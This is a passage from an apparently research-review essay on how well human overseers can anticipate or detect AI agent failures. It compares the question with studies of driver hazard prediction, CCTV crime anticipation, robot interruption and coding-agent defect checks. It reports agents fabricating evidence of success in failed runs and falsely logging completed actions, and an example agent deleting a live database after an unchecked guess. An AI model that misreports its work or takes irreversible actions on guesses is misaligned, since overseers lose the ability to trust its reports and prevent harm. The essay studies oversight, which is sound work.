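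These high scores are consistent with the weak early signals found in other coding agents, because the predictors used whole runs and were trained on dozens of attempts at the same task. An overseer at step 5 has neither advantage. The method behind the table averages over all the steps and ignores their order, so it can't test whether a sign such as acting too soon predicts failure. Gill and colleagues could test stated reasoning in only one model and on one set of tasks, because the other two models' reasoning isn't visible.

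The web-agent researchers hid smaller pieces of information. Their main monitor used counts of loops, repeated actions, failed clicks and similar signs, and measures of how much the agent's choices varied when asked the same question repeatedly. They retrained the monitor without each group of related signs in turn. No removal lowered the AUROC by more than 0.005 on average, less than the variation between test settings. The signs probably overlap, so an overseer who learned to watch for only one of them might lose little, but this experiment can't show which one to choose.

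Hiding the task's requirements had a clearer effect. Zhao and colleagues gave prefixes from 600 runs to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked whether each run had already become unrecoverable. When the model saw only the task's name, it recognised 18.2% of the unrecoverable cases. When it also saw the core requirements, it recognised 28.8%. The benefit depended on the cause of the failure:

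| Cause of the failure | Recognised from the task name only | Recognised with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected requirement | 3% | 22% |
| Unverified assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Problem in the computing environment | 38% | 42% |

Problems in the environment tend to show in the agent's behaviour, but a reader who doesn't know what the user asked for will almost never notice a neglected requirement. Even when the model was given the requirements, it rarely gave a warning before the run became unrecoverable. An overseer should still read the task's instructions before the record, because without them many failures look like normal work.

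Summaries can be unhelpful. Wang and colleagues tried giving their FailFast monitor a rule-based summary of the run's quality alongside the agent's recent steps, but left it out of the final version because they found it distracted the monitor from the steps themselves. Their test didn't cover summaries written by agents, which carry a further risk. In the command-line study, agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, usually once the run had become unrecoverable. An overseer who relied on the agent's summary would therefore be most likely to misjudge the run after it could no longer be saved.

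Stated reasoning needs similar caution because it often becomes misleading on difficult tasks, where overseers need it most, according to Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin in *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*. They had more success tracking how the text moves between broad plans and fine details. A predictor based on these movements reached an AUROC of 0.89 for failures by a coding agent, although task difficulty may account for part of that score. The method didn't work on reasoning from another model, Qwen3-30B.

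A mismatch between what an agent says it will do and what it then does may be a useful warning sign. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Bouzenia and Pradel in which such mismatches occurred in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps but were strongly associated with failure. An overseer needs to see both the agent's reasoning and its actions to spot a mismatch.

None of these studies hid parts of a record from human readers. A proposed experiment would use equal numbers of failed and successful runs of the same tasks, all stopped after the same number of steps. Some readers would see the complete prefix, some would see it with the reasoning, actions, outputs or summaries hidden, and some would see only one of these parts. Every version would include the task's instructions. Comparing d′ between the versions would show which parts people used and which they could do without.

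Agents often repeat a tool's output in their reasoning, so hiding the output may not remove the information. The researchers would have to hide the repetition too. But in the shop's run, hiding the reasoning would remove the only sign at step 3 that the agent had guessed.

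## How well drivers and camera operators foresee events on the road and on screen

Unlike athletes, people who oversee AI agents mostly watch, as do drivers and street-camera operators. Drivers spend much of their time watching people who may not have noticed them, and camera operators can do little except watch and call for help. Researchers have tested both groups with films that stop just before something happens.

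### Predicting hazards on the road

In a hazard prediction test, the viewer watches a film taken from the driver's position. The film cuts to black just before a hazard develops, and the viewer says what happens next. A full answer gives the source of the danger, its location and what it will do, such as "a cyclist by the left kerb is about to swerve around a parked van".

In *What happens next?*, Jackson, Chapman and Crundall (2009) showed novice and experienced drivers films that either went black or froze on the last frame. When the screen went black, the experienced drivers made better predictions than the novices. When the picture froze, the novices did about as well as the experienced drivers did with the black screen. The novices could evidently recognise the cues given time to search for them, so part of the experienced drivers' skill lay in looking at the right place at the right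 moment. An agent's record is more like the frozen picture, because earlier steps stay on the screen. An overseer with time to read it would need this part of the skill less than one trying to keep up with a fast agent.

*Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* (Crundall, 2016) used black-screen films in three experiments with British students. Each answer could earn up to six points, and the table gives the average share of points each group earned.

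| What varied | Drivers per group | Years since passing the test (experienced / novice) | Experienced drivers' score | Novices' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the film | 15 | 3.7 / 2.1 | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Cut-off point | 21 | 6.4 / 1.8 | 79.9% | 69.5% |
| Kind of hazard | 15 | 3.4 / 0.9 | 81.6% | 59.6% |

The experienced drivers did better every time, but the size of their lead is uncertain. In the first experiment, they had 1.6 more years of driving experience than the other group and led by 24 points. In the second, they had 4.6 more years but led by only 10 points. The groups were small, and the experiments used different selections of films.

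In the second experiment, Crundall stopped each film at one of three points and asked viewers how confident they were in their prediction:

| Film stops | Average score | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| When the first cue appears, about 1.25 seconds before the last cut-off | 56.9% | 3.7 |
| About 0.8 seconds before the last cut-off | 79.1% | 4.0 |
| Immediately before the hazard | 88.1% | 4.3 |

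A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 17 metres in 1.25 seconds, so the earliest predictions would be useful on a real road. The experienced drivers' lead in accuracy over the novices did not differ significantly between the cut-offs, which suggests they already had it at the first one, when the pedestrian or car was only just visible. They may have used that first glimpse, or relied on knowing better what tends to happen on such a road (the base rates). The novices in this experiment were less accurate than the experienced drivers but about as confident.

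The third experiment compared hazards that viewers could see coming, such as a pedestrian walking towards the kerb, with hidden ones, such as a pedestrian behind a parked bus. Experienced drivers predicted both kinds about equally well. Novices did much worse with the hidden hazards, which accounted for most of the gap between the groups. To predict the hidden pedestrian, a driver has to treat the bus itself as a cue. An overseer would do something similar by worrying about a deletion script because nobody had checked which database it would run on.

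### Foreseeing a hazard and deciding to react

In older hazard tests, the film plays without stopping and drivers press a button as soon as they see a hazard. Britain added such a test to its licensing procedure in 2002, and Wells and colleagues later linked it to a 17.4% fall in certain kinds of collision. But these tests have often failed to distinguish experienced drivers from novices.

One likely reason is that a button press depends on more than foresight. A driver might see early on that a van is going to pull out but not press, because they expect to cope with it easily. In signal detection terms, drivers with the same sensitivity can have different criteria. The scoring also adds noise, because a press counts only if it falls within a set period. A very quick driver can score nothing for pressing too early, and another can score by pressing at the right time for the wrong reason.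 Asking drivers what happens next avoids these problems because they don't have to decide whether the event is dangerous enough to report.

Ventsislavova, Crundall and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests*, tried both methods on the same 30 films, ten each from China, Spain and the UK. In the button test, which 148 drivers from the three countries took, nationality made a significant difference but experience did not. British drivers responded to 85% of the hazards, Spanish drivers to 80% and Chinese drivers to 70%. The Chinese drivers also pressed less often at other times, which suggests they had a stricter criterion for pressing. The researchers attribute this to people coming to regard many hazards as normal when they meet them constantly.

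Another 152 drivers took the prediction version. This time the experienced drivers did modestly better, predicting 50% of the hazards compared with the novices' 41%, and nationalities did not differ significantly overall. The film mattered more than the viewer, accounting for 72% of the variation that the researchers' statistical model assigned to the two. Some hazards were much easier to foresee than others, and the same may be true of an agent's failures.

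The button test does sometimes work, however. Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting hazard perception testing to the Czech driving context*, gave 225 Czech drivers either the button test or the prediction test, and experienced drivers outperformed novices on both. The researchers had chosen the films partly because they separated the two groups in a pilot study, which made that result more likely. Drivers who had been in a collision reacted more slowly on the button test than those who hadn't, but did not do significantly worse on the prediction test, so their difficulty may have been in deciding to act. This comparison is less reliable, because the groups were unequal in size and experienced drivers had had many more years in which to crash.

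### Training drivers to predict hazards

Drivers can also practise with films that cut to black. In an exercise that Wetton and colleagues tested in 2013, novices said what might happen next, heard an expert's predictions for the same film and then watched the rest of it. Horswill, Hill and colleagues (2023) report in *Further down the road* that the exercise improved novices' reaction-time scores straight afterwards, compared with placebo training, but the benefit was no longer significant a week later. Novices who also did a second exercise, in which they commented aloud on a film and then heard an expert's commentary, had an improvement that also shrank over the week but remained significant.

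Horswill and colleagues designed a longer course to slow this forgetting. Its six half-hour online sessions are at least a week apart and mix five types of exercise. They randomly assigned drivers under 25 to the course or to an untrained control group. The trained drivers scored higher on a hazard prediction test about nine days after the course and again about ten weeks after it, with no significant decline in between. They showed no sign of becoming more confident because of the course, which matters because confident drivers may take more risks.

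The trial doesn't show how much the prediction exercise contributed, because everyone who took the course did all five types of exercise. Drivers also practiced the final test's task during the course, so part of their gain may have come from knowing the format. However, the researchers had previously found in two separate samples that scores on this test were related to drivers' crash records.

There is less evidence that hazard training prevents crashes. An American programme teaches new drivers to recognise situations in which a threat could appear. The National Road Safety Conference's *How to expect the unexpected* reports that young men who took it had 23% fewer crashes than a control group. As Ventsislavova and colleagues point out, the programme did not have the same success with women, and an effect in only one sex could be partly due to chance. *A contemporary examination of the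 effect of driver training* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigns new adolescent drivers to online hazard training, lessons behind the wheel or a control programme, and compares their crash risk.

### Watching for crime on camera

Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues (2004), in a paper also called *What happens next?*, tested whether people can foresee violence and vandalism in surveillance footage. They showed 100 scenes from British towns and cities to 50 professional observers and 50 people without such experience. Eighteen scenes led to a crime, 18 closely resembled those but led to none, and the other 64 were various ordinary scenes. Each clip lasted 15 seconds, stopped before any crime began, and then froze on its last frame for five seconds. Viewers then rated how likely a crime was.

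In *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour*, Crundall and Eyre-Jackson found that camera operators and untrained students could both tell crime scenes from lookalikes, and that gestures and body position were particularly informative. Professional experience did not help. Across both kinds of scene, the operators were right 69.5% of the time and the students 72%. The operators were also readier to predict a crime, which would have meant more false alarms. Most of the operators were men, and a second experiment left open the possibility that women are better at the task, so the difference in sex between the groups could have hidden some benefit of experience.

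The operators favoured neither answer strongly, so their 69.5% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 and an AUROC of 0.76. At that level, an operator who accepted false alarms on 10% of harmless scenes would catch about 40% of crimes. If one scene in 100 led to a crime, the operator would catch about four of the ten crimes in 1,000 scenes and raise 99 false alarms. Real streets should produce fewer false alarms, because most harmless scenes are less ambiguous than the lookalikes. But when crimes are rare, most of a fairly good judge's warnings can still be false.

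Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suspected that the frozen frame had hidden the operators' skill, as it had with experienced drivers. They tested 30 police officers and 30 members of the public on ten clips that stopped just before a real crime and ten similar clips without one. The screen then went black for some viewers and froze for the rest. Overall, viewers predicted a crime in 73% of the crime clips and 35% of the others. The officers seemed better than the public at telling the clips apart when the screen went black and no better when it froze, but this pattern could easily be due to chance (p = 0.078). There was clearer evidence that officers were more willing than the public to predict a crime, whether or not one was coming.

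Viewers also had to choose which of four crimes was most likely, whatever they had answered before. The officers picked the right one for 55.7% of the crime clips and the public for 49.6%. Since everyone had to name a crime, a general readiness to expect trouble can't explain the officers' lead, and they probably did have some extra skill.

The police results also raise a doubt about the driving tests. The officers clearly outperformed the public on the crime clips, and they would have looked like experts if the researchers had not included clips without a crime. Crundall's driving scores came only from films that contained a hazard, and viewers scored zero if they said that no hazard was coming, so drivers who expected trouble everywhere would have had an advantage. *An online hazard prediction test* addressed this by first asking drivers whether there was a hazard and then giving them four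 possible outcomes. Drivers who were better at telling hazardous films from safe ones also chose the right outcome more often, while a general readiness to report hazards made no significant difference. When drivers had correctly recognised a hazard, the experienced ones were still better than novices at choosing the outcome, so their advantage is unlikely to come only from a readiness to report hazards.

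Other studies of camera operators have found little benefit from experience. *The importance of perceiving social contexts when predicting crime and antisocial behaviour* (Grant and Williams, 2011) compared 12 operators with 12 other people on 24 clips, half of which led to a crime. The operators classified 55.5% correctly and the others 46.5%, but the difference wasn't significant, and both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The more successful viewers seemed to notice which people in a scene belonged together and when someone broke social norms. Wijn and colleagues (2013) found no difference between more and less experienced operators, although the clips in that study also froze at the end.

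Operators may have skills that these tests don't measure. *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes* (Howard, Troscianko and colleagues, 2013) compared 11 operators from Manchester's control room with untrained viewers. In the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*, Howard suggests that operators choose to look for longer to resolve ambiguity, much as the rugby professionals waited before moving. Operators can't do this in a test that stops the film early.

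Operators also have to choose what to watch. *Looking for trouble* (2013), a study of two operators at work, found that they spent more time searching on a single monitor than on the wall of screens showing many scenes at once. They chose different cameras by day and by night, perhaps because trouble tends to occur in different places at those times. Someone overseeing many agents would similarly have to choose which ones to watch.

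### Why experience helps drivers more

A driver who expects a pedestrian to step into the road finds out within seconds, and learns from false alarms as well as correct predictions. A camera operator who worries about a group of men but switches to another screen may never learn whether a fight broke out. Long practice under those conditions doesn't meet Kahneman and Klein's requirement for trustworthy intuition. The 11 operators in *Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze* had watched an average of about 10,000 hours of footage each, but only four had received formal training in spotting suspicious behaviour.

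Poor feedback can also leave false beliefs in place. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson describe research in which police officers relied on unreliable signs of lying. Training in one interrogation method included the claim that liars avoid eye contact, but some experiments have found that liars hold it more than honest people do. Interviewers who rarely learn for certain who was lying have little chance to correct such a belief.

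Drivers also get more chances to learn than camera operators do. A short drive through a town offers many chances to predict whether a car will pull out, while an operator might watch for hours without seeing an assault. But seeing incidents often does not necessarily make people more willing to warn of them. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suggest that police officers expect crime partly because they see so much of it, yet the Chinese drivers' exposure to hazards seems to have made them slower to report one. The reason may be that officers regret missing an assault more than raising a false alarm.

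Familiarity with the behaviour probably matters too. The students in the surveillance study had never worked with cameras, but they had spent their lives reading other people's gestures and posture, so the operators had less room to do better than them. Learner drivers have had far less practice at judging traffic from behind a wheel. Local knowledge seems to help even people who can already drive, as drivers in the three-country comparison generally made better predictions for films from their own country.

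A new overseer of AI agents is more like the learner driver than like the student watching a street scene, because people get little everyday practice at reading an agent's record. Experience could therefore help the overseer more, provided that the record contains usable cues and the overseer finds out how the runs end.

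## How well people foresee and notice the failures of robots and AI agents

No published experiment seems to have asked people to read the first part of an AI agent's run and predict whether the run would fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe four recent attempts to predict failure from agents' runs, all of which use programs to make the predictions. Their review covered automatic systems, so it could have missed a study of people. The closest experiments with people test something slightly different. In some, people predict how a filmed scene will end, which is anticipation, or stop a robot partway through a mistake, which is partly anticipation. In others, they look for errors in work that an agent has already finished, which is detection.

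### Predicting how a filmed scene will end

Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Idea, Right?*, tested anticipation much as sports scientists do, by stopping films before the outcome. They showed 30 people, recruited online, 30 short clips of people and robots. In one clip, someone swinging on a rope approaches a tree branch. Viewers said whether the situation would end "well" or "poorly" and then watched the full clip. The researchers deliberately included both predictable and surprising bad endings.

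The researchers wanted to know whether a robot could learn from a bystander's face that it was about to make a mistake, not how well people foresee such mistakes. They filmed the viewers through webcams and trained programs to work out each viewer's answer from their facial movements in the three seconds before the cut-off. The programs therefore learned to recognise what a viewer expected, whether or not it happened. If a viewer wrongly expected a robot to drop a cup, the label for that recording was still "poorly".

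The best programs of each type matched the viewers' answers 51% to 55% of the time, or 58% to 60% when the researchers kept only the 14 viewers who reacted visibly. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) used the same recordings in a competition, and its baseline program had an AUROC of 0.564. These low scores mean that expectations are hard to read from a face, but they aren't evidence that the expectations were wrong.

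The competition data cover 865 recordings from 29 viewers, who answered "well" 54% of the time. If about half of the clips ended well, viewers could have produced that split by foreseeing every ending or by guessing at random. Calculating d′ requires matching each answer with the clip's real ending, and neither paper reports the result of that comparison.

In pilot tests, some viewers also reasoned about why they were being shown a clip. A viewer might see someone about to jump from a high building, expect an accident and still answer "well", because nobody would have published the video otherwise. The researchers therefore asked people to answer intuitively from what they saw on the screen. An experiment with agents' runs would need a similar precaution, because participants who know that researchers picked the runs may suspect that every run is meant to trick them.

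The competition's second set of recordings showed 45 people watching 46 clips to the end. Forty of the clips showed a failure, so these recordings concern detection, capturing people's reactions to failures as they happen.

### Stopping a robot before it finishes a mistake

Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Eyes*, tested 33 people with a real robot that had two arms and a screen for a face. Each participant told the robot to put a can or a bottle on one of two plates, watched it work and said "stop" if they saw it going wrong. In each set of three tasks, the robot did one correctly, picked up the wrong object in another and chose the wrong plate in the third.

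Participants did one set with ordinary cartoon eyes on the screen and one with "mirror eyes", which also showed a small reflection of whatever the robot was looking at. The robot looked at the plate it had chosen before moving its arm there, so the reflection could reveal a mistake several seconds early. Nobody told the participants what the eyes were for. The table gives the average time from the start of the robot's action to the word "stop".

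| The robot's mistake | Ordinary eyes | Mirror eyes | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the wrong object | 5.52 s | 4.66 s | 0.86 s |
| Chooses the wrong plate | 15.76 s | 14.58 s | 1.18 s |

Across both mistakes, people stopped the robot significantly earlier with the mirror eyes. A participant who spoke up when the robot had only looked at the wrong plate had anticipated the error, whereas one who spoke up after it had grasped the wrong bottle had detected an error already made, in time to prevent its result.

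Few participants did the latter. The fastest stop for a wrong plate came at 14.1 seconds with ordinary eyes and 4.3 seconds with mirror eyes. Krüger and colleagues report that some participants stopped the robot about ten seconds earlier with mirror eyes than they had with ordinary eyes. If three of the 33 participants each gained ten seconds, the average gain would rise by 0.9 seconds, so a few early stops could account for most of the 1.18 seconds gained.

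Most of the others appeared to notice the robot looking at the wrong plate but waited for its arm to move before saying anything. This was reasonable, since a robot may look at a plate just to check where it is, and little would go wrong if it put a bottle in the wrong place. But it means that people became suspicious earlier than the time of their "stop" suggests, as can also happen with button presses in a driving test. A study of overseers could avoid this problem by asking them to estimate the risk at every step, separately from deciding whether to stop.

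The robot made a mistake in two of every three tasks, which rewarded people for being ready to interrupt. Krüger and colleagues don't report how often participants stopped it when it was doing the right thing. Without that false-alarm rate, we can't be sure whether the mirror eyes improved people's judgement or made them quicker to speak. Still, the experiment suggests that designers can create an early cue by making a machine display what it is about to act on.

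### The nearest tests with software agents

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched three complete runs by a simple agent moving around a grid, which gave them a chance to learn its habits. They then watched the first 20 steps of another run and predicted the next five. But the agent followed a fixed script written by the researchers, and the participants predicted its movements, not whether it would fail. Someone could predict everything the shop's agent would do, including the deletion, without realising that "orders_copy" was the live database.

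People who use web agents sometimes step in because they expect the agent to fail. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) examined why users intervene while an agent is working. Often they were correcting a mistake they had already seen, such as the agent ignoring a price limit on a pair of shoes. But some stopped the agent to prevent a mistake, especially one that couldn't be undone. They did this particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors, so they may have been relying on the base rate of failure for the task rather than any cue from the current run.

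The strongest evidence from people reading real agents' runs comes from complete runs. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 coding runs to one person with a background in software engineering. Thirty had failed and ten had succeeded, but the reader wasn't told which. For each run, the reader either marked the first mistake or said there was none.

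The reader marked a mistake in 23 of the 30 failed runs and in one of the ten successful ones. If a mark counts as a judgement that the run failed, the hit rate was 77% and the false-alarm rate 10%, which gives a d′ of about 2.0. The agent solved every task in the set only some of the time, so the reader could not have done this well just by recognising tasks it always failed. But there was only one reader, and with only ten successful runs, the reader's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from below 1% to about 45%. Marking a mistake is also not quite the same as judging that the run failed, because a run can contain a mistake and still succeed.

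Shen and colleagues could also check whether the reader's marks came early enough to be useful. They rebuilt the state of the agent's computer at many points in each failed run, restarted the agent from there repeatedly and counted how often it succeeded. This estimates what they call the prefix value,

V(hₜ) = Pr(success | hₜ, the agent, the steps it has left),

where hₜ is the task and the first t steps of the run. Their "decisive step" is the one at which this probability falls the most. The "point of no return" is the step from which they could be statistically confident that the probability stayed below 15%.

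| Where the reader marked the first mistake | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 3 |
| At the decisive step | 2 |
| After it, but no later than the point of no return | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 10 |
| No mistake marked | 7 |

Even with the whole run available, the reader usually pointed to a step after the one where the agent's chance of success fell most. An overseer who waited for the same kind of mistake in a live run would often have warned too late. This may be because the most damaging steps often look harmless. In one 100-step run, the agent's chance of success began at about 60%, fell most at step 42, before the agent had changed any code, and was almost zero by step 52. The first explicit sign of failure, such as an error message or a failed test, came at step 89.

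The prefix value also provides a fair standard for judging human forecasters, because it allows for the agent's random choices. The best possible estimate of the risk of failure at step t is 1 − V(hₜ). Suppose that at step 5, half of an agent's runs on some task have a 70% chance of success and half have a 30% chance. Out of 100 runs, 50 will fail, 35 from the weaker half and 15 from the stronger. Of the 50 that succeed, 15 will be from the weaker half and 35 from the stronger. There are 2,500 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one. A reader who knew every run's exact chances would rank 35 × 35 = 1,225 pairs correctly. They would have to guess at the 1,050 pairs in which both runs came from the same half, and would get about 525 of those right. Their AUROC would be (1,225 + 525)/2,500 = 0.70. A person who scored 0.70 on those runs would therefore be forecasting as well as possible,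 though the same score on other runs might mean that they had missed a great deal.

This standard takes a lot of computation, since mapping each failed run took an average of 331 restarts. There may also be little to see early in a run. Shen and colleagues mapped 60 failed runs by a second, smaller agent, and the decisive step came within the first five steps in nine of them and at the last step in nine others. In those last nine, the agent could still have succeeded until the final step, so a confident early warning would have been unjustified even though it would have come true. Nearly half of this agent's original runs used up all their steps, so the pattern may not hold for agents that usually finish.

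### Missing a mistake in finished code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how people notice an agent's mistakes. In it, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before moving on, they had to run a set of automatic checks and get a pass. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

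The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third. The code with the silent defect passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. In a billing task, for example, it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The code that failed visibly did not pass the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem.

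Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a different choice of defects would have changed the overall figures.

In 34 of the 43 attempts where participants failed to fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it, at 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. A manager who rechecked only the work that overseers were unsure about would miss most of these errors.

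The time people spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair. They weren't typing for 62% of the time on the successful tasks and 43% on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart measurements and breathing did not reliably predict who would find a defect.

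### Where the checking broke down

Almost everyone did some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 attempts) | Round 2 (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
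| Fixed the defect (including one per round by another route) | 10 | 18 |

Many participants reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Neither was likely to expose the missing refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed them, because the balance should then have been zero. To think of that test, a participant had to consider what could be wrong with this program. In five attempts, people produced the evidence they needed but didn't realise what it meant.

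Participants were no more likely to check in the second round, but they were significantly more likely to recognise the defect. They had seen their first-round results by then, and one said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap. Such suspicion can lead people to keep looking, but practice with the tasks may also explain the gain, because there was no comparison group that did the second round without seeing results. The paper doesn't report how often people "repaired" code that was already correct, so d′ can't be calculated.

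More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the association between skill and success was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Like street-camera operators, people who often hand work to an agent may get little feedback about the mistakes they missed.

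Dissanayake and colleagues also measured how often people fixed a silent defect after a visible failure. Participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when the defect was in the next task, and in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when there was one correct task in between. An obvious failure may have made people more careful, and one success may have been enough to make them relax.

The evidence for this is weak. The second figure comes from only six people, and because everyone kept the same order of tasks in both rounds, those six may have been worse at finding defects. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the paper's overall rate of 40% after a visible failure implies 14 fixes, but the two groups total 13. One more fix among the 11 would double the lower rate. Across all the orders, people did about equally well whether the silent defect came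 before the visible failure in a round (39%) or after it (40%).

### When the agent's steps look reasonable

In the programming study, participants judged the code an agent had produced. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice errors when they can also see the agent's steps. Its three detection studies each had 12 participants and used a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

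In the first study, employees of a large technology company gave the agent several tasks at once and could step in at any time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an annual aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had put three items in the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket held only two. Nine of the 12 participants complained that the display was too long, repetitive or hard to follow.

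The second study compared three shorter displays of finished runs. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and how the agent had dealt with them. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. People can miss a mistake in one step of a sensible plan, and a flowchart draws their attention to the plan.

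For the third study, the researchers built a new display that made the requirements and the agent's assumptions explicit. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed (a gain of 0.18). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than users of the original display. All three figures are imprecise because the study had only 12 people. But they fit the programming study, where checking also left people confident in wrong code.

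### What detection can and cannot say about anticipation

People who miss errors in finished work would not necessarily do even worse with a prefix. That conclusion would hold for a perfect reader, who could ignore the later steps of a complete record and so do at least as well as someone who saw only the beginning.

Real readers can be misled by what comes later. In the shop's run, someone who reads step 3 sees the agent guess that "orders_copy" is a test copy. Someone who reads the whole run sees the same guess followed by six steps of tidy work and a note that the bug is gone. Someone who looks only at the new sales report doesn't see the guess at all. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were most like this last reader, because they judged finished code that had passed its checks. Mistakes that begin with a visible guess might be easier to foresee than to notice afterward.

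Other mistakes would be harder or impossible to foresee. Before the agent wrote the code that ignored refunds, a reader might have found nothing suspicious. If the agent had described its plan first, a reader might have noticed that it left out refunds, but only if they knew that refunds mattered. The link between programming skill and success therefore probably also holds for foreseeing mistakes, since a person who can't recognise a faulty calculation in finished code is unlikely to recognise it in a plan.

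The silent defects are also better evidence than the visible failures of how well people can anticipate failure, because an overseer can warn early only by becoming suspicious while everything still appears to be working. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects over the two rounds, but that isn't an estimate of how many failing runs an overseer would catch. Participants had no deadline for each task and could run tests, they had to repair the defect as well as notice it, and they faced no penalty for suspecting correct code. Someone watching a live run has to decide with less information, and false alarms have consequences.

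Many users don't read the agent's early steps. Before the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another gave the agent its instructions, did something else and came back to inspect the result. Eight of the 12 people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also wanted to leave the agent running while they did other tasks. People who work this way can't notice a mistake until the agent has finished.

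## What kind of training improves anticipation

Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* caught more of an agent's silent defects after seeing their first-round results, but the study had no comparison group, so it is hard to say what they had learned. Sports scientists have run many studies with comparison groups. They train viewers with the same kind of cut-off film they use for testing, but then show them what happened next.

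In a standard session, a cricketer watches a video of a bowler until the screen goes black, predicts the delivery and then watches the full clip. As the player improves, the trainer can stop the clips earlier. *Instructional Design for Accelerated Macrocognitive Expertise in the Baseball Workplace* describes this training as the leading example of a research method that trainers have put to practical use. The training meets Kahneman and Klein's condition about feedback because the player learns immediately and unambiguously whether each prediction was right.

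### How much the drill helps

Müller, Morris-Binelli and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Visual Anticipation in Sport Through Temporal Occlusion Training*, pooled 12 studies with 248 participants, from novices to international players. Each study tested a trained group and a control group before and after training. The researchers calculated

d = (trained group's gain − control group's gain) / standard deviation before training.

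The meta-analysis combined 25 effect sizes, some for accuracy and some for speed, and counted faster responses as gains. The pooled effect was 1.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.59). If scores follow a normal curve, a gain of that size would lift an average player above about 89% of pre-training scores.

Speed seems to have improved more than accuracy. When Müller and colleagues left out one study at a time, the effect ranged from 0.87 to 1.17 for accuracy and from 1.50 to 1.75 for speed.

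Some studies tested players with film and others on a court or field. *Effects of Perceptual-Cognitive Training on Anticipation and Decision-Making Skills in Team Sports* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison for experienced team-sport athletes. The 22 studies it reviewed also included other kinds of training, such as following several moving objects on a screen.

| Where the test took place | Müller and colleagues, accuracy and speed together | Zhu and colleagues, accuracy | Zhu and colleagues, speed |
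|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1.26 (0.80 to 1.72) | 1.51 (0.98 to 2.05) | 0.91 (0.38 to 1.45) |
| Court or field | 0.85 (0.40 to 1.30) | 0.65 (0.15 to 1.16) | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.81) |

Both analyses found smaller gains on the court or field, although the difference in the first column could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The two analyses share several trials, so neither independently confirms the other.

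The true effects may be smaller than these figures. Müller and colleagues scored the quality of their 12 studies at 9 to 11 out of 14, and the trained groups had only 8 to 15 people each. Researchers are less likely to publish small trials with disappointing results. One statistical check found signs that such trials were missing (p = 0.018), while another found none missing. Neither check is reliable with only 12 studies. Zhu and colleagues report that only two of their 14 randomised trials described in detail how researchers assigned people to groups.

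The choice of control group matters too. In one trial with football goalkeepers, 13 trained with cut-off films, 13 watched televised matches and 12 did nothing extra. Müller and colleagues compared the film-trained group with the 12 who did nothing extra. A gain over that group could come from watching more football, getting used to the test or expecting to improve.

### Earlier cut-offs against the same amount of practice

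Gao and colleagues dealt with this problem in their badminton trial by giving a comparison group just as much film practice. They randomly assigned 78 university students with at least two years of badminton training to three groups, and 72 finished. Two of the groups did 16 sessions over eight weeks and made 50 predictions per session. After every prediction, they learned whether they were right and which way the shuttle had gone.

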